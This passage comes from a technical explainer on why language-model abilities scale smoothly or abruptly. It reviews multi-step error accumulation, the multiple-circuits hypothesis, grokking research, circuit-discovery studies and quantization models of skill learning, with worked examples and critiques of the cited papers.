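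All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Its accuracy must have averaged about 95.5 percent per turn or less, so first-step accuracy was a poor predictor of later accuracy. Larger models lasted for more turns, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking. But with at most four sizes per family, Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law, and the data cannot show whether F bends.

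They suggest that larger models may contain redundant circuits whose errors cancel out. But combining the answers from several parallel attempts did not reproduce the benefit of a larger model, so that simple kind of redundancy is not enough.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant p. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Two separate effects appeared:

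- **Length.** Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start. Larger models suffered less from this, and models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed close to perfect.
- **Earlier errors.** The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Making the model larger did not cure it.

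A likely reason for self-conditioning is that language models learn to continue the patterns in earlier text, so a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more probable. Removing the earlier turns from the prompt reduced the effect, but asking the model to check its own answers did not fully eliminate it.

Self-conditioning affects the score only under some scoring rules. If a single mistake counts as failure, only the model's accuracy after a correct history matters, so self-conditioning cannot explain Qwen3-32B's short chains under this rule. It matters when a task gives partial credit or lets the model repair its mistakes, because one error makes later steps less reliable and recovery harder.

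Qwen3's reasoning models did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations, and the models' earlier reasoning is not in the prompt when they start a new turn.

Writing out the reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with 670 billion and about a trillion parameters, could not add more than six numbers with 80 percent accuracy. Among reasoning models from 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and OpenAI's GPT-5 2,176. If all steps are equally reliable, the 18-fold gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 corresponds to accuracies of 99.81 and 99.99 percent per step. These models differ in training as well as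 size, so the comparison does not give a scaling curve. The task is also artificial, because a model could in principle add the numbers in parallel and there is only one correct plan, whereas many real tasks have several.

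## The multiple circuits hypothesis

The need for several steps to all succeed bends F towards a slowdown, so it cannot explain the curves that speed up. To explain those, Hu and colleagues proposed that a model contains several circuits, each able to solve the task on its own. Each circuit improves with scale at its own steady rate, and the model scores as well as its best circuit. For example, a small model might convert dates by copying fragments of the worked examples, while another circuit that infers the rule is still too weak to help. If the second circuit improves faster, it eventually overtakes the first, and the score then climbs at the second circuit's rate.

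### Theorem 3

Suppose circuit i by itself would have a pass rate of Pi = exp(−ciN^(−αi)), which is the task scaling law with the circuit's own constants. If the model's pass rate is that of its best circuit, then:

F = log(−log max Pi)

The circuit with the highest pass rate has the lowest −log P, so this becomes:

F = min (log ci − αi log N)

Each circuit gives a straight line against log N, and F follows whichever line is lowest. Theorem 3 states that F is then concave. To see why, take two model sizes and the size halfway between them on the logarithmic axis. Any line's height at the halfway point is the average of its heights at the two ends. No line is below F at either end, so this average is at least as high as the average of F's two end values. This includes the line that F follows at the halfway point, so F never falls below a straight line segment joining two of its points.

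A line that starts higher and ends lower must be steeper, so the local slope increases each time a new circuit becomes the best one. With n circuits, the curve can bend at most n − 1 times. It doesn't bend at all if the circuits have the same exponent, because their lines are parallel, or if the circuit with the largest exponent is already the best one in the smallest model. The hypothesis therefore fits both straight and accelerating curves, and only a slowdown would contradict it.

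The result depends on how the circuits combine, which Hu and colleagues describe inconsistently. Their theorem refers to "majority voting", but the formula uses the best circuit, and elsewhere they write that a question counts as passed if any one circuit solves it. With two circuits, a majority means both must succeed. If they succeed independently, this is a two-step task, so F is convex or straight and never accelerates. Requiring only one success is equivalent to making two independent attempts, which accelerates F even if the circuits are equally good.

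The hypothesis also assumes that the network relies on its best circuit, but Hu and colleagues do not propose a mechanism for this. If the network followed each of two circuits half the time, its pass rate would be the average of theirs. Even a perfect second circuit could not raise that average much above 50 percent until the first one improved, so F would speed up and then slow down.

### Two circuits that cross

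In an invented example, circuit A is better in small models but improves slowly, while circuit B is worse but improves quickly. If r is the model's size relative to 0.1 billion parameters, let

−ln P = 10r^(−0.1) for circuit A, and

−ln P = 40r^(−0.5) for circuit B.

| Parameters | Circuit A alone | Circuit B alone | Best circuit | F | Average local slope since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
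| 0.1 billion | 0.005% | Practically zero | 0.005% | 2.30 | |
| 1 billion | 0.04% | 0.0003% | 0.04% | 2.07 | 0.10 |
| 10 billion | 0.18% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 100 billion | 0.67% | 28% | 28% | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The two lines cross where r^0.4 = 4, which gives r = 32, or 3.2 billion parameters. At that size, each circuit has a pass rate of 0.085 percent, so a model just below or above the crossing would probably answer none of 100 test questions correctly. The score rises fastest at 160 billion parameters, fifty times the size at which circuit B takes over. A visible jump in a score can therefore occur at a much larger scale than the change in method.

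A forecaster who fitted the task scaling law to models below the crossing would recover circuit A exactly and predict a pass rate of 0.67 percent at 100 billion parameters, about one-fortieth of the actual rate. Drawing more samples from the small models would not help, because under the best-circuit rule circuit B has no effect on their scores. A model series like that of Hu and colleagues, which stops at 2.4 billion parameters, would show a perfectly straight F. In their discussion of safety, Hu and colleagues warn that a stronger, unknown circuit could take over in larger models and invalidate any curve fitted to the early stage of improvement.

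### A blend of two straight lines

Hu and colleagues did not fit the formula in their theorem. They assumed two circuits and fitted a weighted average of the two lines, F1 and F2:

F = w1F1 + w2F2, where w1 = e^(−F1) / (e^(−F1) + e^(−F2)) and w2 = 1 − w1

This way of setting weights is known as a softmax. The better circuit has the lower F, so it gets the larger weight. The two weights are equal where the lines cross, and the better circuit gets nearly all the weight far from the crossing. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which seems to be a slip.)

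Unlike the minimum of two lines, this blend is not concave everywhere. If d is the gap F1 − F2, the second derivative of F with respect to log N has the same sign as

d × tanh(d/2) − 2

This is negative only while the gap is smaller than about 2.4 in either direction, meaning that the larger −log P is less than 11 times the smaller. Further from the crossing, F is convex. In the example above, the local slope of the blend would start at 0.1 in extremely small models, dip to 0.06, climb to 0.54 and then settle at 0.5. If the slower exponent is less than about an eleventh of the faster one, the blended pass rate falls for a while even as both circuits improve, a case that Theorem 3 does not cover.

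How much this matters depends on the fitted lines. In the example, the blend is concave from 8 million to 1.3 trillion parameters, so no realistic series of models would reveal the convex parts. The lines could be much further apart on a task such as Dates, if F drops as far there as the plotted axis suggests.

The blend also gives a lower pass rate than the better circuit alone, except where the two circuits cross, because the weaker one still has some weight. With the constants from the example, the pass rate at 100 billion parameters would be 19 percent instead of 28. The blend and the best-circuit formula therefore need different constants to fit the same scores.

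The resulting curves fit the in-context learning scores better than a straight line does, but the blend's two extra parameters would probably improve the fit whatever the cause. A logistic curve also steepens, but gradually, whereas taking the better of two circuits gives two straight segments that meet at a corner. Detecting a corner would require more models near the bend and several training runs at each size. Hu and colleagues call their validation "superficial" and say they do not know whether the proposed mechanism exists.

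### The origin in grokking

Hu and colleagues took the idea of competing circuits from research on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to answer new ones. A common test is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network must add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. It soon answers every training question correctly but fails on almost all the questions left out of training. After thousands more passes through the same training data, its accuracy on those questions rises to nearly 100 percent.

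Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside the network during this delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and reconstructed the method it had learned. The network turns each number into a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations, and scores each possible answer c by

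cos(w(a + b − c))

where a and b are the numbers to add and w is a multiple of 2π/113. This wave peaks at the right answer. The network adds up waves of five different frequencies, which reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel out elsewhere. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance. Removing all the others made it slightly better.

Knowing the method let Nanda and colleagues track the two kinds of circuit separately. To measure how well the generalising circuit worked, they calculated the loss with only the five key frequencies left in. They then calculated the loss with those frequencies removed to measure how well the network did without that circuit. Both measures changed steadily long before accuracy on new questions rose. They divided training into three phases. The network first memorises the examples, then the generalising circuit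 forms, and finally weight decay, a penalty that pulls all parameters towards zero during training, removes what is left of the memorising components. Accuracy rose suddenly in the last phase, when the generalising circuit was already in place.

This supports part of the hypothesis, because one circuit can grow gradually while another keeps that growth from showing in the score. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers usually develop measures of this kind by analysing the finished circuit and then applying them to earlier checkpoints. Such measures are of limited use for forecasting, because researchers need an example of the new circuit before they can look for traces of it.

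#### Why the network switches

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed a reason for the switch. They define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the logits it produces for a given parameter norm, a measure of the parameters' overall size. Weight decay penalises large norms, so training gradually shifts strength to the more efficient circuit. A memorising circuit needs a larger norm as the dataset grows because it has to store every example, whereas a rule for addition works for any number of examples. Above a critical dataset size, the generalising circuit is more efficient. The network still memorises first because the generalising circuit takes longer to learn.

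To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks to contain only one kind of circuit. They trained some on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on so much data that the trigonometric method produced at least 95 percent of the norm of their logits. With more training data, the memorising networks needed a larger parameter norm to produce logits of the same size, but the generalising networks did not.

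The theory also led to two predictions about behaviour that nobody had reported:

- **Ungrokking.** A network that has learned the rule should go back to memorising if it continues training on a small enough part of the data. In the experiments, accuracy on new questions dropped sharply from high to near zero as the researchers reduced the size of this part. The drop came at the same size whatever the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts.
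- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network may end up using both. At least 6 of 200 training runs clearly settled at a middling accuracy on new questions. One example reached 83 percent.

Semi-grokking is hard to reconcile with Theorem 3. The generalising circuit can answer every new question, so a network that always used its best circuit would score close to 100 percent. In the simplified model that Varma and colleagues analyse, the network adds the circuits' logits, and the memorising circuit gives confident wrong answers to new questions. A weak circuit can therefore make the network's answer wrong even when a strong circuit is right. Adding logits also differs from the softmax blend, which averages values of F.

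Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is incomplete, because grokking sometimes happens without weight decay. They also doubt that language models will show the same sharp switch, because ordinary text requires many kinds of circuit, probably with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds. Modular addition has only one cluster of inefficient memorising circuits and one of efficient generalising circuits, with nothing in between.

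#### Training time and model size

A grokking curve follows one network over time, while a scaling curve compares separate networks, each starting from random parameters, so a large network does not inherit the circuits of a small one. The memorising circuit in grokking also answers almost no new questions correctly, so on the axes of Theorem 3 it would not provide a slowly improving line for the other circuit to overtake.

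Hu and colleagues describe grokking as the generalising circuit becoming more efficient than the memorising one during training. In Varma and colleagues' theory, efficiency changes with the size of the dataset, while the generalising circuit's strength grows during training. The difference matters because Hu and colleagues trained their larger models on more text and for more steps, so a switch that depends on the amount of data or training would show up in their curves as a bend at a certain number of parameters. Training models of one size on different amounts of text, and models of different sizes on the same text, would help separate the effect of model size from the effects of data and training.

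#### Competition across model sizes

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, did vary model size. (Shengding Hu was also the lead author of the PassUntil research.) They trained small transformers on modular addition, varying the network's width (hidden size) and the number of training examples, and averaged 11 training runs for each combination. Larger networks needed fewer examples to learn the rule. A network with a hidden size of 64 answered nearly all new questions correctly after training on 3,000 examples, while one with a hidden size of 32 needed 4,000.

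Larger networks can also memorise more, which can make them worse over some range of sizes. With 2,600 training examples, accuracy on new questions first rose as the networks grew, fell to zero for hidden sizes between 24 and 40, and then recovered. Huang and colleagues explain that the smallest networks cannot memorise all the examples, so they have to learn some of the rule. Medium-sized networks can memorise everything and do so, while in larger ones the generalising circuit is efficient enough to prevail over memorisation. This pattern cannot occur under Theorem 3, because if every circuit improves with scale and the best one determines the score, the score can never fall.

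In the experiment that most resembles emergent abilities, Huang and colleagues trained networks on 3,000 addition examples and 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples with random answers, which the networks had to memorise. Accuracy on new addition questions stayed near zero until the model was about 1,570 times as large as one trained on addition alone. The number of random examples made little difference. When the researchers gave the two tasks separate parameters, accuracy rose in smaller models, which supports their view that memorising had used up capacity needed to learn the addition rule. They suggest that language models might behave similarly, since these models have to remember many facts while learning general skills.

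This is evidence that competition between circuits can delay an ability until much larger scales, but the competition differs from that in Theorem 3. Here, the memorising circuits hold back the generalising one, so its performance depends on what else the network has to learn. In Theorem 3, each circuit follows its own straight line without interference from the others.

The measurements are also limited. Huang and colleagues inferred which circuit was active from accuracy on new questions, although they knew of the more direct method of Nanda and colleagues, so they did not observe two circuits at once. In the two-task experiment, they trained three networks at each size and reported only the best result, which can make a rise steeper, as extra attempts do. The models ranged from one layer with a hidden size of 64 to eight layers with a hidden size of 1,024, which is about a 2,000-fold increase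 in parameters by the usual estimate. If the factor of 1,570 is relative to the smallest model, the rise came near the top of this range, leaving few larger models to show the rest of the curve. Huang and colleagues did not calculate F or test whether it was concave.

### Do language models contain several circuits for one task?

Researchers usually look for a circuit by switching off connections between a network's components and checking whether the network can still do the task. Recent work has found that this procedure can often identify more than one circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to report whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The network was small enough that they could check every possible circuit, and 85 of them reproduced its behaviour perfectly. For some of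 these, more than one description of what the circuit computes fit the measurements.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The researchers searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with everything else switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The first set had 1,158 connections and the second had 1,289, with only 96 in common, yet each set chose the right name over the other one in every test sentence. The researchers repeated the search until they had 20 good sets, and the number of connections common to all the sets fell as they found more. One set had only three connections, and the researchers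 could remove any of the three and still find another set that worked.

Earlier researchers had found backup components, which take over when someone disables the main ones. Chen and colleagues argue that their result is different because the alternative circuits coexist in the intact model and each remains causally relevant. This is closer to what Theorem 3 assumes, but their own measurements raise a doubt. When they removed only the first set of connections, accuracy fell to 46 percent, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing, even though about 93 percent of the second set remained. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to the second set, or the rest of the network interferes with it. In both cases, the second set's perfect score in isolation does not show what it contributes when the whole model is running. The search also selects freely from some 32,500 connections,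 so it may sometimes put together a circuit that the model does not normally use.

Even if two circuits are both active, they may be doing the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a sequence by copying a token that had appeared earlier. Circuits extracted using tokens of different frequencies had different connections, but circuits from one frequency range also worked on the others. In every model larger than 70 million parameters, the connections common to most frequency ranges recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal signals between frequency ranges also left the computation intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the extractions had sampled different connections from a single mechanism.

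They also checked that their methods could detect two mechanisms where two existed. They trained small transformers on a task in which one cue meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "answer from memory". In six of these models, they switched off components and confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. Their methods then detected differences in both the structure and function of the circuits. This makes the result for the copying task more convincing, although it does not rule out finer differences, such as in individual features within a component.

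The multiple circuits hypothesis requires circuits that improve at different rates. Two sets of connections that carry out the same computation would probably have similar exponents, so their lines would be almost parallel and F would not bend. Finding dozens of overlapping or interchangeable circuits in one model is therefore weak evidence that multiple circuits explain acceleration.

Some tasks seem to involve several mechanisms, but these don't always compete. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) cites research in which several independent mechanisms contribute additively when a model recalls a fact, and other research that found three interacting mechanisms where earlier work had identified one circuit. It also gives examples of competing mechanisms for balancing parentheses in code. According to the paper, standard methods average over many questions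 and can make several mechanisms look like one circuit. If mechanisms depend on each other or their effects add up, the best-circuit formula does not describe the score.

Different circuits can also handle different questions. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each number. For each group, he measured how much each connection in Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model mattered to the result. The groups formed about five families with similar patterns. Problems with the longer number first belonged to a different family from problems with the longer number second, and swapping the two numbers sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A test that includes both kinds of problem averages the scores of different circuits instead of selecting the best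 one for each question, so Theorem 3 does not apply to the total.

There is less evidence about how circuits change with model size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared circuits for three tasks across sizes of Pythia and Qwen2.5. In the Qwen2.5 models, the circuit for recalling facts changed abruptly above a certain size and collapsed to a single bottleneck. Such a reorganisation could accompany a change of method, but the finding concerns where the computation takes place and does not show that a faster-improving circuit overtook a slower one. Earlier research that Bayat Makou and colleagues cite found consistent circuits for the name-completion task across sizes of Pythia.

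### Testing the circuits on both sides of a bend

A direct test of the hypothesis would measure how each circuit improves with scale, instead of inferring the circuits from the total score. It would need a task on which F clearly bends for individual questions, with several training runs at each size. Researchers could then proceed as follows:

1. Find the circuit that a model well below the bend relies on, and the one that a model well above it relies on.
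2. Show that they carry out different computations, using tests like those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, including a control with two known mechanisms.
3. Look for both circuits in models of every size.
4. Switch off one circuit at a time in each model and measure the pass rate of the other.
5. Plot F for each circuit and for the whole model.

In the worked example, disabling circuit B in the model with 100 billion parameters should reduce the pass rate from 28 to 0.67 percent. Disabling circuit A in the model with 1 billion parameters should reduce it from 0.04 to 0.0003 percent. In each model, disabling the other circuit should have no effect. Each circuit should give a straight line, and the two lines should cross at the bend.

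Other results would support other explanations. If one circuit accounts for all of the model's performance on both sides of the bend, and its F is itself curved, competition is not the cause. If circuit B is absent from small models, there is no straight line in its F to extrapolate from them, and the remaining question is why the circuit appears at a certain size. If the full model does better than either circuit alone, the circuits are combining their outputs. If it does worse than its best circuit, that would be evidence of interference, as in semi-grokking.

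Each of these measurements is difficult. Circuit B's pass rate in the 1-billion-parameter model is about three in a million, so producing one success would take around 300,000 samples. At 0.1 billion parameters, its pass rate is too low to measure by sampling. For tasks with a single correct answer in a fixed format, such as Dates, researchers could instead multiply the probabilities of the correct tokens.

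Switching off a circuit can also damage unrelated parts of the computation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlap even between tasks as different as addition and science questions, whereas circuits made of individual neurons are more specific. A drop in the pass rate after removing whole components might therefore mean only that the model can no longer process the prompt properly. However, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that different groups of neurons can be sufficient for the same behaviour in pretrained language models, so a neuron circuit may not be the only one. Backup components could also hide the effect of removing a circuit.

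Starting with small transformers would avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers could adapt the control task of Bayat Makou and colleagues so that copying from the prompt and answering from memory both give the correct answer. They would then know in advance which two mechanisms to look for, and could train many networks at each size. If the lines for the two mechanisms crossed and the score followed the better one, that would show that the process in Theorem 3 can occur in a trained network. To show that it explains the curve for Dates, researchers would still need to find the two circuits in the models that produced that curve.

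## Skills learned in discrete units

The multiple circuits hypothesis is about different ways of doing the same task. A related theory divides everything a network knows into separate units, called quanta, each of which matters for only a small part of the text. One unit might be the skill of continuing a numbered list. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to explain how the total loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly.

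The theory rests on three hypotheses, which *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) summarizes roughly as follows:

1. Networks reduce their loss by learning discrete computations. A network either has a given unit or lacks it.
2. Networks learn the most useful units first.
3. How often text requires a unit falls as a power law in the unit's rank. If p_k is the share of tokens that need the kth most common unit, then p_k is proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

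### How abrupt gains add up to a power law

Suppose that predicting each token takes exactly one unit. The loss on the token is b if the network lacks that unit and a if it has it. A network that has learned the first n units then has an average loss of:

L = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in the brackets is the share of tokens that need a unit the network still lacks. Replacing the sum with an integral shows that this share is approximately proportional to n^(−α). If every unit uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and L − a is proportional to N^(−α). This is the loss scaling law, with a as the irreducible loss L0.

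For example, if α is 1, b is 1, a is 0 and each unit takes up a million parameters, about 61 percent of tokens need the first unit, 15 percent the second and 0.6 percent the tenth.

| Parameters | Units learned | Average loss | Loss on tokens that need unit 50 | Loss on tokens that need unit 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 0.39 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.058 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 million | 100 | 0.0060 | 0 | 1 |
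| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0 | 0 |

From 10 million parameters upwards, the average loss falls almost tenfold at each step, while the loss on any one kind of token drops from 1 to 0 all at once. These drops don't show in the average because each one changes it so little. Learning unit k removes about α/k of the remaining loss, which is 2 percent for unit 50 and 0.2 percent for unit 500.

The amount of training data can also limit how many units a network learns. Michaud and colleagues assume that a network must see a minimum number of examples of each unit to learn it. If the minimum is 1,000, learning the tenth unit in the example above takes about 164,000 training examples, and learning the hundredth takes about 16 million. Learning ten times as many units therefore requires a hundred times as much data. In general, L − a is proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)), where D is the number of training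 examples. The exponent for training steps is the same if the time needed to learn a unit is inversely proportional to its frequency.

These formulas link exponents that researchers can measure separately. If the exponent for parameters is α, the exponent for data should be α/(α+1). *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* cites the original Chinchilla fit, which gives 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, where the formula predicts 0.25 for data. A later reanalysis of the same runs found 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, give or take 0.02, where the formula predicts 0.26. The theory therefore agrees fairly well with the first fit and poorly with the second.

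*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem with training steps. The quantization model predicts the parameter exponent accurately but usually underestimates the step exponent. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the two exponents are equal. This seems closer to published results, but the paper does not claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling.

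### Five hundred parity puzzles

To test the theory under controlled conditions, Michaud and colleagues combined 500 versions of the sparse parity puzzle in one dataset, which they call multitask sparse parity. Each input has 500 binary control digits and 100 binary task digits. Only one control digit is a one, and its position selects the subtask. Each subtask has its own set of three task digits, and the network must report whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. The subtask frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4, so the hundredth subtask appears about one six-hundredth as often as the first.

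They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and in separate experiments varied the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. Each subtask had a rough network size below which networks failed and above which they succeeded. The average loss over all subtasks followed a power law in parameters, data and training steps. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, but the results for parameters were noisier, possibly because the starting values influenced which subtasks a network learned.

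The experiment shows that many abrupt gains can produce a smooth curve in a trained network. It can't show that language works this way, because the researchers built the separate subtasks and their power-law frequencies into the data.

### Looking for units in language models

For language, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters outside the embedding table, on each of about 10 million tokens. The mean loss of the six smaller models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The researchers left the largest model out of the fit because it did not follow the trend. If the theory is right, this exponent means that learning ten times as many units reduces the loss by only 17 percent.

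If every token depended on one all-or-nothing unit, and all units reduced the loss by the same amount, token losses would cluster around two values. They do on the parity data, but not in the Pythia models. In the Pythia models, losses near zero are the most common, and larger models have more of them. However, most of the mean loss comes from tokens that the model gave a probability between one in 32 and one in 1,000.

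The curves for individual tokens also vary. The loss on one token in a sentence about Indian politics dropped abruptly at a certain model size, while the loss on another in a gardener's sentence about plum trees fell gradually over the whole range of model sizes. Michaud and colleagues borrow two terms from genetics to describe this difference. A prediction is monogenic if it depends on a single unit, like a disease caused by one gene, and polygenic if several units contribute to it. A monogenic prediction should improve in one step, and a polygenic one in many small steps that together look smooth. Most tokens improved at more than one scale, so most would have to be polygenic.

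The theory is hard to refute from loss curves alone, because it can explain a sudden drop with one unit and a gradual decline with many. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that these two categories presuppose the theory. What networks learn may not be discrete, or larger models may learn entirely different things instead of adding units to those of smaller ones. They also had only one training run per model size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise.

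They therefore tried to find the units directly. For each token, they calculated the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each parameter would change the loss on that token. If a model uses the same internal component to predict two tokens, the tokens' gradients should be similar. They grouped tokens with similar gradients and found many groups that make sense to a human reader. In one group, the model had to give the next number in a sequence, as in track listings and tables of contents. In another, it had to predict line breaks in text of limited width.

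Michaud and colleagues tentatively found that the frequencies of these groups roughly follow a power law that matches the scaling exponent for language models, as the theory predicts. But their method puts each token in a single group, which assumes every token is monogenic. They call this assumption "likely unrealistic", and their own token curves are evidence against it. Grouping tokens by the gradients of one model also doesn't show whether smaller models lacked some of the skills, or in what order they learned them.

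### Skills that grow along an S-curve

The quantization model treats learning a unit as instantaneous and does not derive this from how networks train. Yoonsoo Nam and colleagues filled this gap in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, using the same parity puzzles. Their simplified model has each skill built in from the start, so training only has to increase the skill's strength, R, from a small starting value R0 to its full value S. The strength is the product of two parameters, each of which grows faster as the other gets larger. This gives an S-shaped curve in training time T:

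R/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R0 − 1) e^(−2ηpST))

Here η is the learning rate and p is the skill's frequency. If a skill starts at 0.1 percent of its full strength, it reaches 90 percent in less than twice the time it takes to reach 10 percent. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast this with a model that has one parameter per skill instead of two, in which every skill starts to improve immediately.

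The time at which the kth skill appears is proportional to 1/p, and therefore to k^(α+1). With α at 0.6, the tenth skill takes about 40 times as long as the first. The exponents for time, data and parameters are the same as in the quantization model, which are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.6 for this α. The solvable model adds an exponent for compute when model size and training time are optimally balanced. This exponent is α/(α+2), or 0.23 here.

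Real networks also have to discover the skills, so Nam and colleagues extended the model with one adjustable constant for each resource. They set the constants by training networks on a single skill, then used them to predict how networks would learn five:

- **Training time.** The exponent in the formula has to be divided by 22, which means that the network learns 22 times more slowly than the simplified model.
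- **Data.** A network needs about 800 examples of a skill to learn it fully. With 400 it reaches 29 percent of full strength, and with 600 it reaches 50 percent.
- **Parameters.** Each skill takes up four neurons in the hidden layer, and the most frequent skills get theirs first. A network with ten neurons would learn two skills fully and the third to half strength.

The predictions matched the networks' average behaviour well, but the networks took longer than predicted to perfect a skill, because several neurons contribute to it and some learn slowly. They also learned more abruptly than predicted as the amount of data increased. The results for parameters varied widely between runs, since some networks used neurons for rare skills before they had learned the common ones. A small transformer learned five skills at times that followed the predicted power law, but the researchers did not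 test the data and parameter predictions on transformers. They also did not test language, where skills may interact in ways their model leaves out.

### Units that keep improving

In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Ari Brill tries to explain why the units would follow a power law. He uses percolation theory, which studies the clusters that form when neighbouring points on a grid are connected at random. Brill treats possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid and connects two neighbours if the same function can handle both. At a critical density of connections, cluster sizes follow a power law. Each cluster acts as a unit, and in six or more dimensions the exponent α must be 1.

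(This is not the only possible explanation. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* derives a power law from the time a network spends stuck at barriers during training, if the heights of the barriers follow an exponential distribution.)

In Brill's theory, a network does not learn a unit all at once. Each cluster has its own function, which the network approximates more and more closely as it devotes more capacity to it. If n is the capacity devoted to a cluster, the cluster's loss, relative to its starting value, is:

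loss = 1 if n is less than 1, and n^(−c/D) otherwise

D, the dimension of the cluster, is 4 in this theory, and c depends on the type of network. For the common type that Brill considers, c/D is 1. The loss on each cluster is therefore flat at first and then follows its own power law.

The network also learns many clusters in parallel, because it gains most by spreading its capacity over them. When α and c/D both equal 1, the best share of capacity for a cluster is inversely proportional to its rank. When the hundredth cluster gets its first unit of capacity, the tenth has 10 units and the first has 100, so the relative loss is 100 percent for the hundredth, 10 percent for the tenth and 1 percent for the first. Brill concludes that even a prediction that depends on a single unit may improve without a noticeable jump.

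Brill tested the theory on simulated clusters with a simple program that predicts the value of a point from its nearest known neighbour. The loss curves for individual clusters were flat until the program had between 1 and about 20 points, then fell as a power law with the expected exponent, which is 0.5 for this kind of program. The total loss over 50 simulated datasets also matched the theory. But Brill gave the program a complete map of every cluster and did not train any neural networks, which would have to find the clusters themselves.

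The comparison with language models is inconclusive. If a network's capacity is proportional to its number of parameters, the predicted parameter exponent is 1, far above the 0.35 in the Chinchilla reanalysis. If capacity is proportional to the network's width instead, the predicted exponent is 0.387, which is close to the reanalysis. Brill leaves open which assumption is right.

### Learning units out of order

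A smooth total loss is also weak evidence that networks learn the most useful units first. *Coupled Scaling*, a single-author preprint from September 2026, works out what happens if they skip some. Suppose six units account for 30, 25, 20, 15, 6 and 4 percent of the loss. A network that learned units 1, 2 and 6 has 41 percent of the loss left, while one that learned units 1, 3 and 4 has 35 percent left, even though it skipped the second most useful unit.

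Skipping units can also change the scaling exponent. If the contribution of the kth most useful unit falls as k^(−1.6), a network that has room for N units and always learns the most useful ones has an exponent of 0.6. If the unbroken run of learned units at the top of the ranking instead grows only as N^0.25, the exponent can be anything from 0.15 to 0.40, depending on which other units the network learns. Many orders of learning produce a power law, so one cannot infer the order from observing a power law.

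*Coupled Scaling* also examines whether published benchmark results could reveal it. The data cover 29 tasks in four training runs from three families of open models, and include 46 linked pairs, in which one task appears to be a prerequisite for the other. In a simple comparison, the models agreed more often on the order of linked tasks than of unrelated ones, which could suggest a common sequence of skills. But the linked pairs combined an elementary task with a composite one, while the unrelated pairs contained only elementary tasks.

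A fairer comparison paired each composite task with both linked and unlinked elementary tasks. On one measure of when a task improves, agreement was 7 percentage points lower for the linked pairs than for the unlinked ones. On another measure it was 3 points higher, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. The paper concludes that these data cannot identify its proposed mechanism, which concerns the features that a network's architecture and training allow it to reach. The objection applies equally to quanta, because a benchmark score does not show which units a model used.

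### A step or an acceleration?

If a question depends on a single all-or-nothing unit, F is flat, drops once, and is flat again. Hu and colleagues would classify this as mixed growth, because the local slope rises and then returns to zero. The quantization model can also produce a straight line. If a question depends on very many units, and their contributions to −log P follow a power law in rank, −log P falls as a power law in N, as the task scaling law requires.

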